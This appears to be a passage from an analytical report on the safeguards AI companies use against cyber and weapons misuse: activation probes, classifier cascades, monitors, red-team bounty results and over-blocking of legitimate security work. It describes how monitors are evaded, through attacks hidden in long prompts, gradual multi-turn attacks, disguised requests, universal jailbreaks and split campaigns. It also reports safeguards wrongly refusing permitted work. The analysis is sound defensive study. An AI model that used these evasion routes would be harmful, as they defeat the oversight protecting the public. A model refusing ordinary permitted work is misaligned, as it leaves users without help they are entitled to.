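The language model already computes its activations to write a response, so the probe adds only the weighted sum. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the sum takes one multiplication and one addition for each of the 188,416 activations, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

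Anthropic's original weapons classifiers, which were separate language models, added 23.7% to computing costs. Anthropic estimates that the new cascade would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. Nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from the larger classifier, so it depends largely on the share of traffic that the probe passes on.

Independent testers cannot copy the safeguard and test it, because a probe needs the model's internal activations and Anthropic does not give customers access to them.

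### Results against weapons requests

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, all trained to block CBRN content. The oldest evaluated requests and responses separately. Its replacement, an "exchange classifier", evaluated each response together with its request, because some disguised answers look harmless out of context. They then built a cascade of two such classifiers, and finally put a probe at the front.

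| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The headline figure of a 40-fold reduction in compute compares the last row with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. Compared with the oldest system, the reduction is about 29-fold.

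The 0.05% comes from a "shadow deployment" on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system scores real traffic and records what it would have done, without affecting users. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the figure with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for its first weapons classifiers. But by their measurements in the table, the cascade without a probe refused slightly less traffic than the one with it. The probe mainly reduced the computation the system needed, and most of the drop in refusals seems to have come before it was added.

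The 0.05% is the share of all traffic flagged, including any real misuse. Very few people ask Claude how to make nerve agents, so this share is probably close to the false-positive rate.

Scores on a fixed collection of old attacks can overstate how well a classifier works, because real attackers change their approach when something fails. When Anthropic tested low-compute classifiers of this kind in 2025, it cautioned that people should attack them adaptively before relying on the results. For the 2026 system, the company paid outsiders up to $35,000 to get past the defences and get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, defined as a technique that drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found a "universal jailbreak",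 a single technique that drew answers to all eight at that level.

Finding only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that the probe made it harder to break. At the rate measured for the cascade without a probe, the same number of attempts would have found about 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak during the bounty programme for the cascade without a probe either, but expert testers outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

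Cunningham and colleagues also noted that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did. This would be a bigger problem in cybersecurity, where harmless technical requests are far more common.

### Google DeepMind's cyber probes

Kramár and colleagues worked on cyber misuse directly, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. These probes examine the user's messages but not the model's replies.

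The training set had only 3,175 examples. The tests deliberately differed from the training data, as live traffic would. Harmless test prompts included ordinary coding requests, long prompts filled with code, and "hard negatives", which are legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach happened. Security experts wrote or selected the short attack prompts. Other attack sets contained requests hidden in very long prompts, conversations that gradually turned malicious, requests combined with known jailbreaks, or requests disguised by a language model.

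The table compares three of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers instructed to act as a classifier. The "selected probe" is the one they chose for further experiments.

| Test | Selected probe | Attention probe | Plain linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts wrongly flagged* | | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
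| Short hard negatives | 6.71% | 10.07% | 11.41% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations | 11.48% | 3.28% | 8.20% | 19.67% |
| Long coding requests | 1.23% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 9.98% | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Gradual attacks over several turns | 26.25% | 35.91% | 63.32% | 13.51% |
| Attacks in long prompts | 3.03% | 87.88% | 99.13% | 6.06% |
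| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 2.40% | 70.48% | 8.74% |
| Requests disguised by a language model | 42.46% | 43.39% | 47.56% | 20.65% |

The plain linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts because it averages its score over the whole prompt. If 50 harmful tokens score 5 and the other 899,950 score −3, the average rises from −3 to about −2.9996. The attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but it still missed 88% of the attacks because its weight was spread over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

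The selected probe instead calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. This reduced the misses to 3%, even though the probe had trained only on short prompts. Taking the highest score risks false alarms on longer prompts, which have more chances to score high by accident. One design built around single highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

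Long inputs matter for a model like Opus 4.6, which may read large parts of a software project during one task. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. Cunningham and colleagues limited the recorded attacks to 20,000 tokens when they compared probe designs, so we can learn little about longer inputs from those comparisons.

No classifier was best at everything. Flash missed half as many gradual and disguised attacks as the selected probe but wrongly flagged about twice as many hard negatives. The probe may have struggled with gradual attacks because its training set contained only 41 of them. The error rates for harmless security conversations are also rough. They are all multiples of 1.64%, or one in 61, so that test probably had only 61 conversations.

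A cascade of the probe and Flash worked better than either alone. It had a lower overall error than Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, and its error was lowest when it sent about 8% of requests to Flash. The error estimates are uncertain enough that the exact ranking could change with another test set. The saving is much more certain, because the cascade seldom uses Flash.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite other researchers who argue that doing so is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. In the test with disguised requests, they counted an attack as successful only if it passed the monitor and also produced a harmful answer. This excluded requests that passed the monitor but were worded too strangely for the model to act on.

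### Why cyber requests are hard to sort

Besides resembling defensive requests, malicious cyber requests look somewhat like everyday programming, which is one of the most common uses of these models.

Defenders use attackers' vocabulary because they study attackers' tools. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American college students defend live systems against professional attackers. Language models were more likely to refuse when the students used words such as "exploit" and "payload", and also when they said they had permission. The study concerned the models' own refusals, but a probe trained on similar examples could easily acquire the same bias.

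A classifier that works from the conversation alone also cannot verify permission, since anyone can type that they have it.

Experts have the same difficulty when they label examples. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity specialists reviewed 300 requests and kept 150 after discussing their disagreements. They put 50 of these in a category for ambiguous cases, where either limited help or a refusal would be reasonable. The appropriate response often depended on missing information about authorisation and on how much operational detail the user wanted. A probe trained on two labels has to classify such a request as one or the other.

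*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the two-label approach for this reason. It proposes comparing what a response would add to an attack with its value for defence. This describes the decision better, and a company could train probes on ratings of both. The decision would still be hard when the same answer is very useful to both attackers and defenders.

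### Words, phrasing and model updates

A probe can score well on tests without having learned to recognise harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the same collections as the training data. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 43% on harmful prompts from two other collections. A simple program that only counted words did nearly as well as the probes on prompts from the original collections, which suggests that much of what the probes detected was vocabulary and phrasing.

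The researchers then replaced the dangerous content of harmful prompts with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread". The probes correctly recognised only 8% to 37% of these altered prompts as harmless. When the researchers also rephrased the sentences, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had learned how people tend to word harmful requests in those collections.

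Probes did somewhat better a year later. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on questions where the same alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless examples, and these probes clearly outperformed a classifier that used only the text. Their advantage shrank on a different set of prompts, and they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, as much defensive security work does.

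David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, found a partial remedy that takes little extra compute. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it, and took the activations at that point. This raised AUC, the percentage chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, by up to about 4 points on kinds of attack absent from the training data.

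These experiments used openly available models rather than Claude, and most of their probes were much simpler than Anthropic's. They show what can go wrong if a company trains a probe on too narrow a set of examples. Anthropic has not published enough about its cyber probes to show whether it avoided this problem.

A probe can also go wrong after testing, because its weights fit one particular model and updating that model changes the activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model and left the probe unchanged. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 main comparisons, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, and fell by at least half in one.

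A company could easily overlook this if it tested only how well the probes rank prompts. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, but all the scores had shifted relative to the threshold. A simple fix is to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold. A company that releases models as often as Anthropic does has to do this routinely for every release.

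### Ten million exchanges, 100 attacks

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose customers have 10 million exchanges with a model, 100 of them malicious, and the classifier catches 90% of the malicious exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. These numbers are invented, although the 0.05% matches the flag rate of Anthropic's weapons classifier.

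| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 90 of about 5,090 flags are correct, or 1.8%. In general, if a fraction *m* of exchanges is malicious, the system catches a fraction *c* of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the others, the share of correct flags is

*cm* / (*cm* + *f*(1 − *m*))

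When *m* is tiny, the result depends mostly on the ratio of *m* to *f*. Here the classifier flags 1 in 2,000 harmless exchanges, but only 1 in 100,000 exchanges is malicious. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add only ten correct flags. If 10,000 exchanges were malicious instead of 100, about 64% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

In this example, human reviewers would have to read about 57 flagged conversations to find one attack. At five minutes each, 5,090 flags would take 424 hours, or 53 eight-hour working days. A large company could handle that workload if the 10 million exchanges were a month of traffic, but might struggle if they were an hour of traffic. Review also comes too late to stop the 90 attacks, unless the system holds back every flagged response until someone has read it.

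Automatic blocking stops those 90 attacks at once, but it also blocks 5,000 harmless exchanges. These errors would probably fall mainly on people who do security work, whereas if they were spread evenly, most customers would rarely encounter one. If security work made up 1% of the traffic, or 100,000 exchanges, and all the wrongful blocks fell there, the system would block 5% of those exchanges. Someone who had 50 of them in a day would then have a 92% chance of at least one wrongful block, assuming the errors were independent.

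The 5% is plausible. Google DeepMind's selected probe, used without a language model, flagged 6.7% of short hard negatives and 0.7% of ordinary coding requests. At 0.7%, 10 million ordinary coding requests would produce 70,000 false flags, so a company at that scale would need the second stage of a cascade before it could block requests.

A company can reduce the damage by using different thresholds for different actions, for example by blocking only the highest scores and sending the middle range to reviewers. It can also wait for several flags on one account before acting. With a uniform false-positive rate of 0.05%, an innocent customer with 100 exchanges has only about a 0.1% chance of two or more flags. For the security worker whose rate is 5%, the chance is 96%. Counting flags works well against random errors but does little for people whose legitimate work consistently resembles an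 attack. To clear them, a reviewer needs information that is often missing from the conversation, such as who the customer is and whether the owner of the target has agreed.

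## How outside observers judged the announcement

Most reporters wrote mainly about the 500 flaws and gave the safeguards a paragraph or two near the end. None of the main news reports quoted a security expert from outside Anthropic on whether the safeguards would work. Readers therefore had only the company's description, which some reporters altered.

### Blocking in the news reports

In early February Anthropic already had the probes, but routine blocking was only a possibility. Axios kept that distinction, writing that the company's response "may include" tools that could block traffic. SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026), a trade press report, did the same. The Hacker News, another trade outlet, mentioned only "additional guardrails" and not the probes.

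Nolan (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* that Anthropic was expanding its enforcement, "including the ability to block traffic identified as malicious". A reader could easily take this to mean that the company was already blocking attacks, or was about to. A small online digest, ypyl (2026), wrongly reported in *Anthropic Opus 4.6 Discovers Over 500 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in Open Source* that Anthropic had implemented "strict real-time monitoring systems in Opus to block potentially harmful scenarios".

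The error made the release look safer than it was, since a probe by itself only raises an alarm.

### The argument for wide release

Anthropic's Logan Graham made the main public case for the release. He told Axios that the company wanted to "put the tools in the hands of defenders as fast as possible". He also said he wouldn't be surprised if models like this became a main way, or even the main way, to secure open-source software.

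There is a good argument for general sale with monitoring. When a maintainer fixes a flaw, every attacker loses it, so defenders gain a lot from searching in bulk. Anthropic can't do all the searching itself, since it needed outside help just to validate and patch its first few hundred findings. General sale lets thousands of developers check their own code, and monitoring is supposed to catch the minority who search other people's code to attack it.

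Getting the tools to defenders "as fast as possible" is different from getting them to defenders first, which is what Nolan paraphrased Graham as wanting. General sale gave everyone the tools on the same day. Defenders had a head start only on the flaws that Anthropic had found and reported before the launch. The argument also depends on good monitoring, and Anthropic had published no evidence of how well its monitoring worked.

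### Release on judgement

The most detailed criticism came from people who study AI safety and policy. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a two-part review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic's procedures were breaking down because the model had become too capable for the tests. If a model passes every test for a dangerous ability, he wrote, the company should either presume the model has that ability or accept that better tests are needed. He said Anthropic instead acknowledged the problem and decided largely on judgement, which he called "vibes".

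Mowshowitz listed the scores of three successive models on Anthropic's cyber challenges, which add up to 35 of 49 for Sonnet 4.5, 40 for Opus 4.5 and 45 for Opus 4.6. At that pace, the next model would solve all 49. He also thought it "not okay" that Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber abilities.

Mowshowitz nevertheless agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6. He was worried about later models, because he no longer trusted the same procedures to produce the information needed to justify stopping a release when necessary. He also considered Anthropic's system card much better than anything its competitors published.

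Other critics he quoted took a similar line:

- Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, called some of the current cyber tests "literally useless" and wanted independent evaluators with real authority.
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous, but objected to Anthropic "marking their own homework".
- Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, thought the problem went well beyond Anthropic. Developers were finding it hard to rule out dangers with question-and-answer tests, he wrote, and "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in".

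Painter also said a company might hesitate to adopt further costly protections by itself because a less careful competitor might not follow and might take its customers.

The missing threshold was probably a more serious problem for the safeguards than the saturated tests, because a threshold in the RSP would have required a specific level of protection. Without one, there was no set amount of misuse that the probes had to catch before Anthropic could sell the model.

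### What security researchers said

Few named security researchers seem to have discussed the safeguards in February or March. One exception is Josh Bressers, who has worked in open-source security for many years and apparently wrote AI Skeptic's undated blog post *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my*. He liked Anthropic's account of the search for vulnerabilities but thought that preventing misuse was "probably impossible". He pointed out that even if Anthropic found a way to admit only honest users, attackers could go to plenty of other model providers.

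OpenAI made much the same prediction in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the day Opus 4.6 came out. It wrote that many models with strong cyber abilities would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching.

This is a strong objection to the idea that one company can prevent AI-assisted attacks, but a weaker one to having safeguards at all. Sending an attacker to a less capable model is still useful, and maintainers can use the time to fix flaws. How useful depends on how long the leading model stays ahead, which Bressers did not estimate.

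Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said of the protections that "Anthropic's serious defenses are only in place for bio." Mowshowitz quoted this alongside posts by Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous specialist in jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak for Opus 4.6 and joked about the model trying to hack the US National Security Agency's website.

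Greenblatt's comment fits what Anthropic had disclosed, since its real-time classifiers at that point were aimed mainly at biological and chemical weapons. Pliny's result is evidence that a skilled user could get past the model's refusals, but Pliny had no way of knowing whether a probe had been triggered, because probes alert Anthropic and not the user.

### OpenAI's choice on the same day

OpenAI also released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February. Nolan called OpenAI's approach "more cautious" than Anthropic's. That is mostly right, although OpenAI's restrictions were looser than the news reports suggested.

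Anthropic and OpenAI began from different rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP, has a "High" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

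OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. In one test, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI considered these results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and it had no definitive evidence that the model qualified. An outside firm, Irregular, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI still applied the High safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

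It isn't clear whether Opus 4.6 would have received the same rating. Anthropic had shown that the model could find large numbers of flaws, but OpenAI's definition also requires exploiting them, and the February results included no complete attacks.

| At launch | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Company's formal cyber rating | None | High, as a precaution |
| Access through the API | Immediate | Delayed |
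| Routine blocking of cyber misuse | Possible later | In use |
| Identity checks for cyber work | None | For frequent high-risk use |
| Published error rates for cyber monitoring | None | Yes |
| Published outside test of cyber safeguards | None | Yes, about 10 hours |

*OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported that OpenAI was withholding full API access, which would let customers automate the model at scale, and limiting sensitive uses to vetted professionals. The vetting scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, covers work such as penetration testing and taking malware apart to study it. OpenAI also offered $10 million in API credits for defensive work.

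But OpenAI gave logged-in users the advanced cyber abilities by default. Only frequent users of high-risk functions had to verify their identity. OpenAI also wrote that its monitor blocks high-risk dual-use content. This is hard to reconcile with default access, and OpenAI did not explain it. The API delay did not keep the model from developers. TechInformed reported that the model was already rolling out in Copilot, a widely used programming assistant.

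### How well OpenAI's monitor worked

OpenAI's monitor has two stages. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then classifies that content as harmful, high-risk or acceptable. OpenAI tested the second stage on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline requests and jailbreaks that had evaded an earlier version.

| | Share of dangerous content caught | Share of flags that were correct |
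|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four flagged responses were therefore false positives. The rate could be lower in ordinary use, because most real requests are easier to classify, or higher, because attacks are much rarer than in the test. OpenAI said it had accepted more false positives to catch more misuse, and warned that security workers might be affected.

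Testers also got past the monitor, finding six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, or about one every 229 hours. In a separate exercise lasting 2,151 hours, they found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. OpenAI concluded that getting past the monitor took a lot of effort.

That conclusion looks optimistic given another result in the same document. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours of manual work. It needed only one message, and with up to 200 tries per request it succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests. An attacker who tried this on the live service would risk strikes against their account, since OpenAI also tracks suspicious behaviour by account. That risk would matter less to someone who had many accounts or needed only one answer.

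For comparison, attackers found one serious weakness in Anthropic's weapons classifiers in an estimated 1,736 hours. The tests used different definitions and rules, so their results can't be used to rank the two companies. But they suggest that how well a company blocks weapons requests is a poor guide to how well it can guard against cyber misuse.

### What each approach risked

Anthropic risked letting an attack succeed before anyone responded to an alert. It had also left itself free to decide how strict to be, so outsiders had no commitment to judge the result against.

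OpenAI risked obstructing defenders, because false blocks interrupt honest work and holding back the API delays people who want to build defensive tools on it. OpenAI acknowledged that a criminal might pass its vetting, that its identity-verification supplier might make mistakes, and that banned users might return under new names. It also warned that an attacker could divide a campaign into small steps that each look low-risk, which is just as much a problem for Anthropic.

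A formal rating gives critics a specific standard to hold a company to. On 10 February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law. The group argued that the High rating required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have implemented them. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Fortune reported that in July experts were still questioning whether OpenAI had implemented them properly.

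The dispute was about misbehaviour by the model rather than misuse by customers, but it shows that a company can contest the meaning of its own threshold after a model has reached it. Nobody could bring a similar complaint about Opus 4.6 under the RSP, because Anthropic made no comparable promise about cyberattacks in that policy.

### Did anyone test the probes independently?

No published independent test appears to have covered the Opus 4.6 cyber probes. Anthropic did not list the probes among the subjects CAISI and AISI examined, and it published no results from the two institutes' work on the ASL-3 safeguards.

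Mowshowitz complained that the public got "zero details" of the two institutes' assessments. This is fair about the safeguards but too harsh about the cyber testing, since Anthropic described CAISI's week of tests and the new vulnerabilities it found. He also pointed out that AISI had only three working days to test an early version of the model. Anthropic reported those tests as part of its work on misalignment.

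A test of a model's cyber abilities doesn't measure how well its safeguards work. In a later account of its work, AISI explained that it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. AISI has not said publicly whether it did the same with Opus 4.6, but a tester looking for a model's limits has good reason to remove anything that might interrupt the model.

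Customers could send Opus 4.6 malicious requests and record how often it refused, but they could not see the probes' scores. If Anthropic closed a customer's account, the customer would not know whether a probe, an older classifier or a human investigator had led to the closure.

OpenAI's arrangement with AISI shows that a better test was possible. OpenAI gave the institute a version of its model with the monitor switched on, then reported how often the institute's jailbreak succeeded without publishing the jailbreak. Because the Opus 4.6 probes flagged requests without alerting the user, Anthropic would also have had to tell the testers which of their requests were flagged. It could have done that in confidence and published only the overall detection rate.

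## Automatic blocking and its false positives

Customers can't tell when a probe flags them if it only alerts Anthropic. They began to notice the company's cyber safeguards two months after the launch of Opus 4.6, when people doing security work in Claude Code started getting error messages instead of answers.

### The first blocks

By 6 April 2026, PiunikaWeb, a website that covers software faults, had reported that Claude Code had suddenly stopped helping with exploit development and vulnerability analysis, tasks that had worked a few days earlier. The error message mentioned "violative cyber content" and Anthropic's usage policy. One user, Tim Becker, tried to resume several exploit development sessions and got the error every time. A developer known as Theo found that Claude Code failed when asked to analyse its own source code. In a discussion that began on GitHub on 5 April, at least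 one user reported that Claude Code's agents failed when they came across security-related material in a project.

PiunikaWeb did not name the model, but it was probably Opus 4.6, since Opus 4.7 came out ten days later. An employee of Cursor, a programming tool that offers Claude among other models, later described the cyber safeguards in Opus 4.7 as "stricter than in 4.6", which implies that 4.6 had some by then. The error message did not show whether one of the six February probes had caused the block.

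Anthropic had posted a notice on its help site that it was rolling out new cyber protections, which might flag some legitimate work. The notice linked to a form for requesting an exemption, which the company had not offered in February. PiunikaWeb could not find out how long approval took.

Becker argued that the blocks affect the wrong people, because real attackers run models on their own machines and no sophisticated attacker would waste a zero-day by sending it to Anthropic's servers. The point about zero-days is plausible for elite groups. But the claim that real attackers run their own models is too sweeping, since the people behind the extortion and espionage that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 used a commercial AI service.

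### Opus 4.7 as a trial run

Anthropic made blocking a standard feature with Opus 4.7, which it released on 16 April. In the launch post, Anthropic described safeguards that "automatically detect and block" requests that indicate prohibited or high-risk cyber uses.

A week earlier, Anthropic had announced Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, and had said it would test new safeguards on less capable models first. Opus 4.7 was the first such model. Anthropic expected its experience with customers to help it eventually release Mythos-class models to everyone.

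The gap between the two kinds of model was large. *Section 3*, the unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports a test in which models tried to exploit crashes in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 had some success in 15.2% of trials. Mythos Preview had some success in 84.0%, and in 72.4% it ran code of its own choosing, which is what an attacker usually wants. (Nearly all of its successful runs used the same two bugs. Without them, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%.)

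Mythos Preview also had probes, but they did not block anything because Anthropic had already vetted everyone who could use the model. It therefore interrupted its users less than Opus 4.6 did, although it was more capable and more dangerous. Anthropic had not vetted ordinary Opus 4.6 customers, so it relied on the classifier to block misuse instead.

Anthropic also experimented during training with making Opus 4.7 less capable at cyber tasks specifically. If the model lacks an ability, Anthropic doesn't have to block requests for it, which avoids false positives. But defenders lose the ability too, and Anthropic can't restore it for the ones it trusts.

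### What Anthropic blocks

The probes on Mythos Preview monitored three categories of activity: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, and other dual use such as finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic planned to block prohibited use and most high-risk dual use on later, generally available models. In July, after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a longer scheme with four categories and many examples.

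| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, hiding from antivirus software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, moving from one machine to another inside a network | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
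| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably an error |

In the July post, Anthropic conceded that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it classes as prohibited use, including ones for avoiding detection and for copying data out of a network. Its help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, describes prohibited uses as having "little to no legitimate defensive application". Anthropic prohibits these techniques because they help attackers far more than defenders. The blocks could therefore affect a tester who wants to know whether a client's antivirus software would notice an intruder. Security workers can apply for relief from the blocks on high-risk dual use, but the ordinary application does not cover prohibited use.

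Finding vulnerabilities can be high or low risk. Anthropic wanted to block Fable 5 only from "high-uplift" finding, where other widely available models could not find the flaw. The company reasoned that if many models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable find and fix it too.

That goal is sensible but hard for a classifier to meet. A request to check a file for security flaws looks the same whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a few experts would notice. The difference may not appear until the model is well into its answer. The boundary also moves whenever another company releases a better model, so Anthropic would have to keep revising the classifier to apply the same rule.

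Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the scheme determines whether Anthropic will allow, monitor or block a request. Anthropic also listed offline monitoring among its safeguards, so the kind of detection it announced in February continued alongside the blocks.

### Why a harmless message can trigger a block

Some of the blocked messages were harmless in themselves. In a Cursor forum thread titled *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a user writing a work scheduler for an assembly line reported getting the error after typing "hello!". Another user got it repeatedly after typing "Go ahead" to approve a plan Opus 4.7 had just proposed.

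When the model answers a new message, it also processes the earlier messages and any files or search results it has been given. Its activations for the newest words depend on all of this material, so "Go ahead" produces different activations after a discussion of exploits than after a cake recipe. A probe can therefore give the same words very different scores.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page about two later models, confirms that the safety checks cover everything the model reads. This includes files, web search results, material from connected services and the model's memory of earlier chats, so text that the customer didn't write can trigger a block.

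Checking only the newest message, rather than the whole conversation, would miss a great deal of misuse, because a message such as "Go ahead" has no meaning without the plan it approves.

A false positive tends to repeat, because the wrongly flagged passage stays in the conversation and may set off the classifier again with every new message. According to PiunikaWeb, researchers had to abandon their sessions and start again, and one called the experience "absolutely obnoxious". Restarting a short chat loses little, but an agent may have spent hours building up its understanding of a program. Restarting might not help if the passage is in the project's files, because the agent will probably read them again.

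### Counting the complaints

In April, Claude Code users filed more than 30 complaints on GitHub about usage-policy blocks on apparently harmless work, according to The Register, as summarised in SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. Another summary, AllMind's *Claude Opus 4.7 has turned into an overzealous query cop, devs complain*, gives the earlier rate as two to seven a month.

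Some users reported blocks on security work, including teaching material for a cybersecurity lab. Others reported blocks on requests unrelated to cybersecurity, including prompts written in Russian and work in structural biology. People who already had Anthropic's approval for cyber work also reported that the API did not recognise it, which looks like an administrative fault rather than a classifier error.

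Thirty complaints are very few for a product with so many users, and most people who get an error don't report it. Press coverage may have encouraged others to complain. The increase is good evidence that something changed in April, but it can't show what share of legitimate requests Anthropic blocked.

The Cursor forum thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* provides some independent support. In it, a Cursor employee told users that the errors came directly from Anthropic and that Cursor was seeing "a lot of false positives on legit code". This is stronger evidence than any one complaint because Cursor could see errors across many customers, although the employee gave no numbers.

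Some of the forum reports are hard to explain as cyber false positives. Users described blocks on a web calculator, on changing a setting from true to false, and on every request they made. Some suspected a fault in how Cursor communicated with the model. One user, working on a tool for auditing AI outputs, decided the block was reasonable because the request could have looked like an attempt to bias a system. The error message in Cursor mentioned only the usage policy, so users could not tell which rule they had supposedly broken.

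### Fable 5 and the weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first generally available Mythos-class model, on 9 June. Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

The cyber safeguard is a cascade of a probe and a classifier, like the one Anthropic had already built against weapons requests. The classifier makes the final decision, according to SC Media's account of the system card. Anthropic trained the new classifiers on examples of harmful cyber exchanges and on attacks generated by automated testers.

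The safeguard is deliberately broad, covering exploit development and the other steps of an attack, such as gathering information about a target and moving through its network. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in an internal evaluation, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on such tasks. An external partner found that the model complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, even when the partner combined them with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

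These are the clearest published measurements of what blocking achieves, but both tests were fairly easy to defend against. The internal evaluation included no attempts to evade the safeguards, and the other test used public jailbreaks, which Anthropic could prepare for. Anthropic wrote that, in more demanding testing before launch, government institutes, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

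When a cyber request to Fable 5 is flagged in Anthropic's own apps, the system normally sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of refusing it, and tells the user about the switch. Anthropic calls this "fallback". Opus 4.8 has its own blocks, which stop some of these requests too.

Fallback makes a broad classifier easier to tolerate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Fable's classifier wrongly flags 20% of a security worker's requests and Opus 4.8 blocks 10% of those. The worker gets a weaker answer 18% of the time and no answer 2% of the time, compared with no answer 20% of the time under outright blocking. But fallback helps least on the hardest problems, which are the main reason to pay for the stronger model.

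Anthropic acknowledged that many users still found the safeguards too broad, and it cited their complaints as a sign of how strong the safeguards were. Complaints show that a classifier blocks a lot of harmless work, but it can still miss attacks, so the red-team results are better evidence of strength.

### The argument over hidden safeguards

The loudest dispute in Fable's first week was over a different safeguard, which limited the model's help in developing other advanced AI models. Unlike the cyber blocks, it took effect without notice to the user. After protests, Anthropic promised to make it visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

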